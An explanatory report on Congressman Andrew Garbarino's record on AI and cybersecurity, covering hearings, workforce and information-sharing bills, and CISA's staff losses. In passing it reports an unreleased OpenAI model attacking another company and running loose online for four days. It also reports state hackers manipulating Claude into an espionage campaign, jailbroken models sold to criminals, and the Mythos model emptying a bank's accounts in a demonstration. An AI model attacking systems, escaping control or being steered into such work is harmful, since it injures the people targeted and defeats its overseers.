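# Andrew Garbarino's record on AI and cybersecurity in the US House

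## The cybersecurity subcommittee, its first AI hearings and the workforce bills, 2023 to 2024

Andrew Garbarino is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Long Island, New York. Since July 2025 he has chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, which oversees the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The committee questions the department's officials, demands documents from them and writes bills that set the department's powers. Garbarino led its Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection from 2023 until he took over the full committee, though short accounts often date that post to 2023 and 2024. He was still subcommittee chairman when Axios' *Cyber bipartisanship on the brink* (2025) quoted him in April 2025.

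Much of the subcommittee's work concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure includes systems such as power, water, telecoms, hospitals and banks, whose failure would endanger the public. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it generally cannot order the private companies that own most critical infrastructure to fix a flaw or adopt a safeguard. It publishes guidance, circulates warnings and helps those who ask. Congress has authorized mandatory reporting of cyber incidents, but a reporting requirement does not oblige companies to prevent them.

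A member introduces a bill as its sponsor, and other members may sign on as cosponsors. The House refers it to one or more committees. At a meeting known as a markup, a committee amends the bill and votes on sending it to the full House. The House and the Senate must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it (or Congress must override a veto). A bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

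### The December 2023 hearing on President Biden's AI order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Garbarino convened the subcommittee on December 12 to examine what the order meant for DHS and CISA. In his opening statement, he summarized their part as two jobs, securing AI technology itself and developing ways to use AI in cyber defense (House Homeland Security Committee, *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*, official transcript, 2024). Eric Swalwell of California, then the subcommittee's ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), highlighted one part of the second job, a pilot program in which AI tools would find and repair vulnerabilities on federal networks autonomously.

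Garbarino described the order as a first step toward building security into the foundations of AI. He called its deadlines ambitious and said its effect would depend on how DHS and CISA carried it out. He wanted them to work with the federal agencies and the owners and operators of critical infrastructure who would receive their guidance, so that the guidance met recipients' needs. He promised that the subcommittee would oversee the work.

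His main advice to CISA was to fold AI into its existing programs and avoid building new ones just for AI, because "at its core, AI is software." Swalwell took much the same view. He praised CISA's new AI roadmap for working through existing efforts, including Secure by Design, through which CISA urges manufacturers to make products secure before they sell them, and the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program.

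There is a good practical case for this approach, since security teams already know these methods and CISA would not have to start from nothing. Its limit is that an AI model can go wrong because somebody tampered with its training data, even if all the surrounding code is sound. At a later hearing in May 2024, Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the full committee's ranking member, agreed that many established security principles carry over to AI, but added that the government also had to work out which vulnerabilities are unique to it. Garbarino had said the previous December that nobody could identify all the future uses of AI, so CISA should keep revising its guidance after the order's deadlines had passed.

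Four people testified, all from companies that sell technology or security services:

- Ian Swanson, chief executive and founder of Protect AI
- Debbie Taylor Moore, who led global cybersecurity at IBM Consulting
- Timothy O'Neill, chief information security officer at Hitachi Vantara
- Alex Stamos, chief trust officer at SentinelOne

Garbarino asked the four witnesses to address how AI could help attackers and how it could help defenders detect threats and find weaknesses before attackers exploited them. He also invited them to bring questions they could not yet answer. The session lasted two hours. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, listed the safe introduction of AI into critical infrastructure among its topics. No official from DHS or CISA was on the panel, but Garbarino meant to use the testimony to prepare questions for both. He sent all the witnesses further written questions afterwards.

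Garbarino differed most clearly from the Democrats on money. Swalwell argued that CISA could not use AI well, or deal with the threats AI creates, without enough staff and funding, and he urged colleagues to reject any proposal to slash its budget for fiscal year 2024. Garbarino's opening statement did not mention the budget. Swalwell also warned that deepfakes could move markets and change election outcomes, and he thought watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can recognize it) would help but would not be enough. He put more weight on allies than Garbarino did, pointing to the AI security guidelines that CISA and its British counterpart had issued two weeks earlier with the backing of agencies from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and other countries. Thompson made a milder complaint, reminding members that the subcommittee's previous chairs, both Democrats, had already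 held hearings on AI and quantum computing (Thompson, 2023, *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*).

These were differences of emphasis, and Swalwell called the subcommittee's year productive. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when he returned to office. Garbarino had asked for CISA's AI work to continue past the order's deadlines, but after the revocation the order no longer required the agency to do any of it.

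### His questions at the May 2024 hearing

The full committee, then chaired by Mark Green of Tennessee, held its own AI hearing on May 22, 2024. Green presented it as a follow-up to Garbarino's December 2023 session. The transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025), shows that Garbarino spent most of his five minutes of questions on the workforce.

Garbarino began with Chinese state hackers, who had been "prepositioning" in American critical infrastructure. This means breaking in during peacetime and keeping a foothold from which to attack if a conflict starts. He said US intelligence agencies had found AI useful for detecting this activity, which is harder to spot than an intrusion that relies on injecting malicious software. He asked Troy Demmer, a co-founder of Gecko Robotics, how he was thinking about the problem. Demmer, whose company makes wall-climbing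 robots that inspect physical structures, left the cyber side to the other witnesses and talked about the vulnerability of roads, bridges and dams. Garbarino did not ask anyone else, so he got no answer on detection.

Garbarino next asked Michael Sikorski what the government had to do to bring enough people into cyber work. Sikorski was chief technology officer of Unit 42, the threat research and incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and taught cybersecurity at Columbia University. He recommended reaching students earlier, for instance through hacking clubs at high schools and universities, and then training recruits on the job. He had learned much of the trade on the job himself, in a development program at the National Security Agency.

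Garbarino pressed Sikorski on whether Congress had a role. He said that more than half a million cyber jobs were open in the United States and that the lack of people to defend against attacks "keeps me up at night". He did not expect AI to fill the gap, saying it "can only bring us so far" and that defenders still needed "that human element". Sikorski thought Congress could help by creating programs that are easy to apply to and that build broad technical ability, since recruits can learn specialized skills later. He warned against expecting quick results. When he taught cyber agents at the FBI, he had found it very hard to train people with no technical background. Garbarino closed by saying that companies should hire for skills and worry less about degrees.

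In 2024, before the committee had taken up its main workforce bill, Garbarino was mostly worried about a shortage of people. By the end of 2025 he was stressing the need for AI, a position compatible with his earlier one. At an event that December, according to CyberScoop's *Key lawmaker says Congress likely to kick can down road*, he said that human intervention alone could not hold off adversaries who use AI, and that AI would have to be part of the country's cyber defense.

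### How many jobs are unfilled?

Supporters of the workforce bills repeatedly cite a shortage of about half a million cybersecurity workers. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Advances “Cyber PIVOTT Act,” Adopts 119th Congress Oversight Plan* (2025), Michael Guest, a Mississippi Republican, said the United States had over 500,000 vacant cybersecurity jobs. Sylvester Turner, a Texas Democrat who opposed the main bill in 2025, accepted that the country was 500,000 workers short.

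It is less clear what the number covers. Garbarino and Guest were both talking about all kinds of employers nationwide. *Democrats Abandon Cyber PIVOTT Bill, Citing Federal Layoffs* (2025), an account of the debate from Guest's office, adds a note to Turner's words that presents the same figure as a shortage in the federal cyber workforce. That is hard to believe, given that the entire civilian federal workforce is only a little over two million people. None of the three members gave a source or a method when citing the figure. Even if the national total is right, it doesn't show how many of the jobs would suit a beginner with a two-year qualification, or how many are in government, where the main bill would send its graduates.

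### The Cyber PIVOTT Act

That bill is Mark Green's Cyber PIVOTT Act (Providing Individuals Various Opportunities for Technical Training). Green first introduced it in the fall of 2024 as H.R. 9770, and the committee approved it 27 to 0, but it died when that Congress ended. He reintroduced it on February 5, 2025 as H.R. 1000, with Garbarino among ten original cosponsors. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 438. Coyle found in *S 438 Introduced* that the two versions differ mostly in formatting.

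The bill would have CISA set up a scholarship program with community colleges, technical schools and other institutions that offer two-year courses. The text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cyber PIVOTT Act* (2025), opens it to four groups:

- students who have enrolled in a two-year cyber degree or comparable certification but have not started it
- students in the first semester of such a course
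- people whom CISA's director identifies as qualified to enroll, such as career changers and holders of a high school diploma
- students on shorter technical certifications that prepare them for government cyber work

The courses can be in cybersecurity or in "cyber-relevant" fields. The U.S. Senate's companion text, the *Cyber PIVOTT Act* (2025), defines those fields to include AI and quantum computing.

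CISA would pay for full tuition, academic and lab fees, travel, lodging, stipends, internship costs and certification exams. In return, students would complete at least four practical exercises, such as hacking competitions or lab work, at least one of them in person. They would also intern with a government body or a critical infrastructure operator in a rural area or a sector that CISA considers high-risk. For students who need a security clearance, CISA would have to begin the process at least a year before they finish. This is sensible because a graduate still waiting for a clearance cannot start many of the jobs the program is meant to fill.

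Graduates owe two years in a cyber role with a federal, state, local, tribal or territorial government. Military service can replace this obligation, and a graduate who goes straight to a four-year degree can serve afterwards. Students who drop out, fail to keep up their grades or refuse to serve are liable for repayment. Those who default before completing a year of service owe the whole scholarship, either at once or as a federal student loan with interest running from the date of the award. The section on repayment amounts does not cover someone who quits in the second year of service.

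CISA and the colleges would aim to enroll at least 250 students in the first full academic year, then double the intake annually until it reached 1,000 in the third year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, they would also have to draw up a plan for reaching at least 10,000 students a year within a decade. The yearly targets depend on available appropriations, which Congress would have to approve separately. Even 10,000 students a year is only about 2 percent of the half-million figure, so the bill makes more sense as a way to supply junior staff to government offices than as an answer to the national shortage Garbarino described.

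### A unanimous bill turns partisan

The committee approved H.R. 1000 by 17 votes to 8 on February 26, 2025. The roll call in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Action* (2025) shows Garbarino voting yes with 15 other Republicans and one Democrat, Julie Johnson of Texas. The other Democrats had turned against the bill because the Trump administration was firing cyber staff at CISA and elsewhere and had frozen hiring, not because of the bill's design.

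In *Markup Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (2025), Thompson called a scholarship that depends on government service "a bait-and switch at best" if the government is getting rid of the people who already do the work. Turner pointed out that Washington was not honoring the scholarship programs it already had. Even Johnson, who voted for the bill, called it "all hat, no cattle" because of the cuts and the lack of funding, CyberScoop reported in *Cyber workforce legislation vote gives rise to partisan rift*. Green replied that CISA had lost only about 3 percent of its staff and that the existing programs were on pause, and he accused the Democrats of playing political games. Ryan Mackenzie, a Pennsylvania Republican, said a no vote contradicted what the country had been telling young people for years.

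The bill partly addresses Thompson's point. CISA's director may excuse a graduate from repayment who can document real efforts to get a government job within two years of finishing the program and received no offer. Graduates can also serve in state or local government, where a federal hiring freeze does not apply. But the director decides on exemptions case by case, so students would have no guarantee of one when signing up. State and local jobs were also at some risk because the administration had frozen grants that support those governments. On balance, the Democrats had identified a real risk to students, though an amendment making the exemption a right would have removed much of it. The committee approved the bill without amendment.

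At the same meeting, Republicans voted down two resolutions by Thompson demanding DHS documents on topics including the department's workforce and cybersecurity activities. The votes were 13 to 8 and 13 to 10, with no vote by Garbarino recorded on either. In April he said publicly that he was "not thrilled" about the earlier firings at CISA, Axios reported, which put him somewhat closer to the Democrats' concern than Green had been.

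### Who carried the bill after Green

Green left Congress in July 2025, and Garbarino succeeded him as committee chairman. Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican who, like Garbarino, was an original cosponsor, took over the bill. In late August she filed its text as an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2025), which decides what amendments members may offer on the House floor. Members often try to advance a stalled bill by attaching it to a larger one. On September 8 the House agreed to let her become first sponsor of H.R. 1000, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket.

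Garbarino's personal contribution to the Cyber PIVOTT Act is modest. He cosponsored it from the first day and voted for it in committee. In December 2025, as chairman, he said the committee was working on the cyber workforce and that he expected some changes to Biggs's bill, but he did not say what they would be. As of July 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 1000 (119th)* still listed Biggs's takeover of the bill ten months earlier as the latest action, and the full House had not voted on it.

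### On-the-job training at DHS

A smaller bill, the DHS Cybersecurity On-the-Job Training Program Act, would address the shortage by creating a voluntary program, run by CISA, for DHS employees who want to move into cybersecurity from other work. According to Morgan Luttrell's office (2025), a designated director would design the curriculum, recruit participants and report to Congress each year on participation and results. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 3208* (2024), also directed the department to encourage participation through measures such as continuing service agreements, in which employees commit to stay on after training. This commitment is much looser than the two years a PIVOTT graduate would owe, and participants would already have government jobs, so Thompson's bait-and-switch objection hardly applies.

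The earlier version got further than Green's bill has, passing the House on September 24, 2024, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Turner introduced a new version, *H.R. 1034*, on February 5, 2025, with Luttrell, a Texas Republican, as his only original cosponsor. Turner died a month later, and Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, became first sponsor on November 20, 2025. Congress Docket's *DHS Cybersecurity On-the-Job Training Program Act* still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. By then Garbarino had chaired that committee for almost a year.

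Both bills will have to start again if Congress does not pass them before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. CyberScoop's *Andrew Garbarino* notes that Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and that a lame-duck session remains before they take over. A Democratic majority could revive the PIVOTT scholarships, which the party's committee members backed unanimously in 2024. But in 2025 they objected to the administration that would be hiring the graduates, and that administration stays in office until January 2029.

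## Committee chairman in 2025: information sharing, a shrinking CISA and AI-assisted espionage

### The June 2025 hearing on securing AI

On June 12, 2025, in his last weeks as subcommittee chairman, Garbarino held another hearing on AI. His prepared opening statement, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Adversaries Increasingly Weaponize AI* (2025), begins with AI's benefits. Companies were already selling AI tools that find and manage vulnerabilities, analyze threats, track regulatory compliance and automate responses to attacks. He thought the shortage of skilled defenders made these tools even more important.

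Garbarino said attackers were also using AI to develop ransomware and to impersonate trusted people with fake audio and video. He said that phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords or money, had grown by nearly 1,200 percent since generative AI reached the public in late 2022. He gave no source for the figure, and the timing alone doesn't show how much of the growth AI caused.

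In December 2023 his main advice to CISA had been to treat AI as software. By June 2025 he was also describing attacks specific to AI models, which tamper with the training data or inputs to make a model less accurate. He also raised AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and asked how much decision-making people should hand over to them, but did not offer an answer. He wanted developers to build security in from the start and coordinate closely with the government, but he proposed no new requirements for them. The witnesses came from Securin, Microsoft, Trellix and Cranium AI, so once again he heard only from private companies.

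### Winning the chairmanship

Mark Green announced that same month that he would resign from Congress once the House had voted on the Republicans' large budget bill. Late on July 21, the House Republican Steering Committee, which recommends committee chairs, chose Garbarino to succeed him over Michael Guest of Mississippi, Carlos Gimenez of Florida and Clay Higgins of Louisiana. The decision took two ballots, according to Roll Call's *Steering Committee taps Garbarino to serve as Homeland Security chair* (2025). Garbarino was only seventh in seniority among Republicans on the Homeland Security Committee, but he sat on the Steering Committee and was close to Speaker Mike Johnson. House Republicans approved the choice the next day.

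Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Select Garbarino as Homeland Security Chairman* (2025) describes him as the most moderate of the four and best known for cybersecurity. Semafor's *House Republicans tap Garbarino as Homeland Security chair* (2025) reports that in his pitch to colleagues, he instead emphasized his part in impeaching Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's homeland security secretary, and his work for New Yorkers affected by the September 11 attacks.

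Garbarino listed his priorities as securing the border, confronting terrorism, strengthening cybersecurity and hardening national defenses, in that order (House Homeland Security Committee, *Homeland Republicans Applaud Rep. Garbarino's Appointment as Chairman*, 2025). He did not mention AI. The committee also had to oversee immigration enforcement, for which Congress had just provided $170 billion, so he now had to split his time between that and cyber policy. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, took over the cybersecurity subcommittee.

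### How the 2015 information-sharing law works

Garbarino's most pressing cyber task as chairman was to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on September 30, 2025. A company that has been attacked often holds data that could protect others, but its lawyers may advise against sharing it because customers might sue over their privacy and sharing with competitors might look like an antitrust violation. The 2015 law reduces those risks for companies that follow its rules.

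Suppose a regional electric company notices that one of its office computers keeps contacting an unfamiliar server at night. Under the law, the case could run like this:

1. The company monitors its own network, which the law authorizes it to do for cybersecurity purposes. Its analysts trace the traffic to a malicious file attached to a fake invoice.
2. The analysts record what would help others recognize the attack, such as the server's address and a digital fingerprint of the file. The law calls these details cyber threat indicators. The analysts also write a rule that blocks the server, which counts as a defensive measure.
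3. They remove personal information that has no direct bearing on the threat, such as the name of the employee who opened the invoice.
4. They send the rest to DHS through an automated channel that CISA runs, and directly to another electric company.
5. CISA passes the indicators on to federal agencies and other participants. A water utility blocks the server before anyone there opens the same invoice.

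The law protects the electric company from lawsuits over the monitoring and the sharing, and the exchange with another electric company does not violate antitrust law. The company also keeps its trade secret protection for what it shares. But the law doesn't excuse poor security that may have let the attackers in, and it doesn't require the company to share any information.

### What Garbarino's bill would change

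Garbarino introduced H.R. 5079 on September 2, 2025, with Michael McCaul of Texas as cosponsor. It is known as the WIMWIG Act, from the initials of its title. The text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025), would extend the 2015 law to 2035 and make several changes that concern AI:

- It states that the law does not prevent companies from using AI built or deployed strictly for cybersecurity when they monitor networks and share data.
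- It lets companies use such AI to strip out personal information before sharing.
- It allows for AI in the automated channel through which DHS receives and distributes indicators.
- It spells out that a security flaw in an AI system can count as a cyber threat indicator, including a flaw somewhere in the supply chain.

These clauses mostly confirm that using AI is allowed, since the 2015 law does not forbid it. The clause on personal information deserves the most scrutiny because the bill sets no accuracy standard for AI filters, which could process far more data than human reviewers.

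Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he told Roll Call he would still like Congress to add others, such as one for distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). In these attacks, someone trains a model on another model's outputs to copy it. Garbarino's bill as introduced does not mention distillation.

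The rest of the bill is meant to get useful warnings to more people. DHS would have 90 days to develop a plan for reaching small and rural operators of critical infrastructure, many of which have no cybersecurity staff. The government could also give selected people at infrastructure companies a "one-time read-in", which is access to particular classified information without a standing clearance. A version of Garbarino's text dated September 3, on file with the House Rules Committee, extends these read-ins to people chosen by owners and operators of AI, so AI companies could learn about classified threats to their own systems.

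### Grants for states and towns

Ogles's companion bill, H.R. 5078, the Protecting Information by Local Leaders for Agency Resilience (PILLAR) Act, would renew the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program for ten years. Through the program, DHS helps state, local, tribal and territorial governments pay for their cyber defenses. The federal government would cover 60 percent of the cost for a single applicant and 70 percent for a group, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Advances Chairman Garbarino, Rep. Ogles Bills to Preserve Critical Cybersecurity Tools* (2025). That share would rise by five percent for applicants that adopt multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) by fiscal year 2028.

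The bill covers the protection of government systems that use AI and encourages grant recipients to adopt it where applicable. It would also make state and local governments plan for the long-term cost of what they buy with the grants. The two bills complement each other, because a town needs someone to act on the warnings it receives.

### From a unanimous markup to a stalemate

The committee took up both bills on September 3, a day after Garbarino introduced his own. It approved the WIMWIG Act 25 to 0, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy, and advanced the PILLAR Act with support from both parties. Garbarino told members that it was essential to renew the 2015 law before it expired (*Chairman Garbarino Delivers Opening Statement in Markup for Cybersecurity Reauthorizations*, House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). The agenda also included August Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism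 Risk Assessment Act, on how foreign terrorist groups might use AI to recruit and radicalize people.

Despite the vote, Garbarino's bill still had a long way to go, because the House had also referred it to five other committees. Congress did not act in time, and the 2015 law and the grant program both expired at the end of September, as the government shut down. The funding bill that ended the shutdown in November temporarily revived the law.

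That month the House passed the PILLAR Act, Pfluger's bill and another by Ogles that would create a task force, led by CISA and the FBI, on hackers backed by the Chinese state. Garbarino's own bill was not among them. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Applaud House Passage of Committee Legislation to Bolster Cyber Defenses* (2025), he urged the Senate to pass the three bills.

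The White House wanted a "clean" ten-year renewal, meaning one without other changes, but Garbarino said at a Washington event on December 16, "I don't know if I can get that passed in the House." Some conservatives associated the law with the agency CISA, which has the same initials, and its past work against online disinformation, according to The Record's *House Homeland Security chairman keeps attention on cyber issues* (2025). Garbarino thought the renewal would have to be attached to a bill that Congress had to pass, such as one to fund the government. CyberScoop reported that month that he expected another short extension in the meantime.

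He was right about that, and Congress has since renewed the law only for short periods, with lapses in between. The latest renewal, part of a stopgap funding bill in September 2026, runs to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will not support one without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency. Peters has two bipartisan bills that would extend the law through fiscal year 2035, but Paul has blocked any long-term extension.

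Congress could still extend the information sharing law through the annual defense bill, as Garbarino suggested. The House version of the bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not, according to Starks in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators in November to keep the extension, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. A plain extension would preserve the legal protections but not necessarily make Garbarino's changes on AI. As of October 2026 the House had not taken up the WIMWIG Act itself, and in November Bennie Thompson still listed an extension of the state and local grants among his plans for the next Congress.

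It is hard to say how much damage the uncertainty has done. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting, and that the fight had distracted Congress from other cyber problems. Supporters of renewal tend to describe more damage than this, although Daniel's members were already used to sharing and had less reason than newcomers to stop.

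### CISA loses a third of its staff

Daniel also noticed that CISA was sending out fewer alerts over the same year, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars". By the end of President Trump's first year back in office, CISA had lost about a third of its staff, or roughly 1,000 people, through firings, other cuts and ordinary departures. That was far more than the 3 percent Green had cited in February 2025.

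The administration has since tried to reverse some of this. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, promised to refill about 600 jobs. By September CISA had screened and hired about 250 people who were waiting for security clearances, Smalley reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026). Yet the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by another $700 million. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, write that this could lead to 900 more layoffs, while Thompson refers to 900 positions. Cutting 900 positions could mean fewer than 900 layoffs, because an agency can give up a vacant position without firing anyone.

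Garbarino has said little in public against the cuts since his mild complaint about the firings in April 2025. *Garbarino Marks One Year as Chairman of House Committee on Homeland Security* (Office of Rep. Andrew Garbarino, 2026) cites 20 committee bills that passed the House and more than 20 DHS leaders who testified, but does not mention CISA's losses. In September 2026 he released a 103-page committee report on threats to the country 25 years after September 11, which warned that AI was making complex attacks possible for unsophisticated attackers. Thompson responded that the cuts at CISA had helped create "dangerous security gaps", according to Billy House's *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks* (Newsday, 2026).

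Thompson's argument is strong but incomplete. If AI makes attacks faster and more common, small utilities and local governments will need more help from CISA, which has fewer people to give it. But nobody has measured well which abilities the agency lost when it lost staff. In August 2026, House Democrats asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to find out, according to DiMolfetta's *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (2026).

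A month later James Walkinshaw of Virginia introduced the CISA Force Structure Assessment Act with Thompson and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee. The bill would require CISA to review whether it still has the people, training and certifications it needs, including for threat hunting, incident response and the risks of AI. Ramirez accused Republicans of "a lack of interest in safeguarding our nation's cybersecurity" (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). The review would help Congress decide how large CISA should be, but the bill would not restore any jobs.

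Ramirez's charge fits some Republicans better than others. Republicans in Congress approved some of the cuts and resisted others. Politico reported on July 29, 2026 that a growing number wanted to rehire staff and restore funding, after an unreleased OpenAI model had attacked another company and spent four days loose on the internet. Raw Story's *Republicans scramble to rescue security agency after gutting it to appease Trump* (2026) summarizes that report and names Ogles and Morgan Luttrell among those who changed their minds. Luttrell had once voted to stop CISA from paying its director's salary. Garbarino had expressed his unease more than a year before they did.

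### Two years without a confirmed director

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His first nominee, Sean Plankey, waited months for a Senate vote and withdrew in April 2026. Nick Andersen had become acting director that February. By law, his temporary term ended on September 24, but the administration kept him in place through a bureaucratic maneuver.

Garbarino and Thompson largely agreed about Andersen. Garbarino said Andersen was doing "an excellent job" and that he would gladly support his nomination. Thompson credited Andersen with bringing stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership", a criticism of the administration that Garbarino did not make. Both statements appear in Starks's *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (2026).

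A week later, on November 9, Trump instead nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analytics company Palantir. Garbarino praised Andersen again, said he looked forward to reviewing LoSapio's qualifications and urged the Senate to do so promptly, Matishak and Smalley wrote in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (2026). As a House member, Garbarino has no vote on the nomination. At LoSapio's Senate hearing on November 19, he gave only general answers when senators asked how he would rebuild the agency, Geller reported in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026). If the Senate does not confirm LoSapio before it adjourns, Trump will have to nominate him again and the new Democratic majority will decide.

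Thompson expects to chair the House committee again from January 2027. He said in a statement for Starks's *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (2026) that he wants to speed up CISA's rehiring and make sure the agency has the expertise to help others withstand AI-enabled attacks.

### The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a report describing such an attack. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that hackers backed by the Chinese state had manipulated its AI model, Claude, into carrying out large parts of an espionage campaign against companies and government agencies around the world. The hackers worked through Claude Code, a tool that Anthropic sells to programmers.

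Accounts differ on how much the AI did alone. The Record called the campaign the first reported fully automated cyberattack. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "partially autonomous", with minimal human involvement. The committee's wording is safer, because people chose to misuse Claude and had to manipulate it into helping. The committee relied mainly on Anthropic's account of what happened and who was responsible.

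On Bloomberg television the following week, Garbarino argued for using AI in cyber defense, as he did again in December. On November 26 he, Ogles and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, who chaired the oversight subcommittee, wrote to Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to request witnesses for a joint hearing of Ogles's and Brecheen's subcommittees on December 17.

The letters treated the campaign as evidence of what a capable state can do with commercial American AI even when the provider has strong safeguards and responds quickly. They added that AI's speed and scale make it attractive to spies but also valuable for detecting them. The hearing was therefore to cover AI's uses in both attack and defense, along with cloud and quantum computing.

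Quantum computing was on the agenda because of a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later", in which spies steal encrypted data and keep it until a quantum computer can break the encryption. According to the letters, hackers might use AI to steal the data, which would put government and infrastructure data at risk long after the theft. Quantum Xchange was there to advise on moving networks to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

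Garbarino was already looking into two other Chinese hacking campaigns, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, but had made less progress. At the December 16 event he said the committee had sent follow-up questions to DHS and others two or three months earlier and was still waiting for answers. He was discussing possible legislation with the House's select committee on China, but nobody had started drafting it. The Federal Communications Commission had just voted to repeal some of the security rules it adopted after Salt Typhoon, and Garbarino doubted he would have voted the same way.

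He was more hopeful about the next day's hearing on AI. He wanted the experts to explain "what is happening out there in the world" to Congress, whose average age he jokingly put at about 75. He hoped members would then "take that ball and run with it".

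## Frontier AI for defenders and new bills for CISA, 2026

The committee continued to study AI in 2026, mostly in private sessions, so the public record consists mainly of what participants chose to say afterwards. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed committee staff on their most advanced cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Garbarino was also hosting private roundtables with technology executives. Also in April, NCITE, a counterterrorism research center, showed members "jailbroken" AI models, whose safety restrictions have been removed or bypassed. NCITE had found that extremists were increasingly turning to such models.

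### The Mythos demonstration

In May, Anthropic executives gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) that is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nickel and Miller (2026) wrote that only a small group of researchers, agencies and technology companies had tested it by then. In Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), a committee aide said in general terms that members saw how AI can identify software vulnerabilities and reason through them.

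Garbarino was more specific at a Punchbowl News event in late June, in remarks published in the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). He said that Anthropic's staff told Mythos to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty the accounts, and that it did. He said it could also find and fix the same vulnerability. He did not say whether the bank was a simulation, though it almost certainly was. A demonstration like this shows that a model can carry out such a theft, but not how often it would succeed against a real bank with a security team watching.

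James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said the briefing made clear that "we have entered a new era of cyber threats". Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, planned a hearing, and the committee's Democrats asked Anthropic for a classified briefing, CyberScoop reported.

Garbarino concluded from what he saw that attackers will use these models to work at "computer speed", and that people defending their systems by hand will not keep up. He argued that Congress usually reacts after something has gone wrong, which would be too late in this case, and that defenders need access to models like Mythos now so they can find and repair flaws before an attack. The committee applied this argument to federal agencies, and Garbarino also had water utilities, power plants and pipelines in mind.

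The White House had reportedly opposed Anthropic's proposal to let more organizations use Mythos, according to a House letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta, an Ohio Republican.

### How well the argument holds up

Ogles's subcommittee held its hearing on June 4. According to *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), the subject was how frontier models, AI agents and AI coding tools affect cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The witnesses were Sandra Joyce, vice president of Google Threat Intelligence; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor; and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

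Three of the four spoke for companies that build or sell AI and security products. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes those three but only names Guariglia.

The testimony supports the first step well, that attackers will have powerful AI. Joyce said criminals were advertising jailbreaks and bots on underground markets for as little as $99 a month. The advertisements suggest demand, though they don't prove that the products work. Meserole estimated that other countries used to take 12 to 18 months to match the abilities of new American models, and that the gap had shrunk to four to six months. He partly attributed this to distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. If he is right, defenders who get a new American model early have only a few months' head start.

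Joyce also pointed to Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group that has embedded itself in American infrastructure. Its presence there is evidence of intent and access, but not of attacks at machine speed.

The second step, that people cannot keep up by hand, is truer of some tasks than others. Ogles said that finding a serious unknown flaw in widely used software had until recently taken skilled researchers months, and that frontier models were "collapsing that timeline". But Cable told him that state and local governments and infrastructure operators had many basic vulnerabilities open to attack. A small water utility may already know, without using Mythos, that it should replace an old password or install an update, but it may need somebody with the time to do the work.

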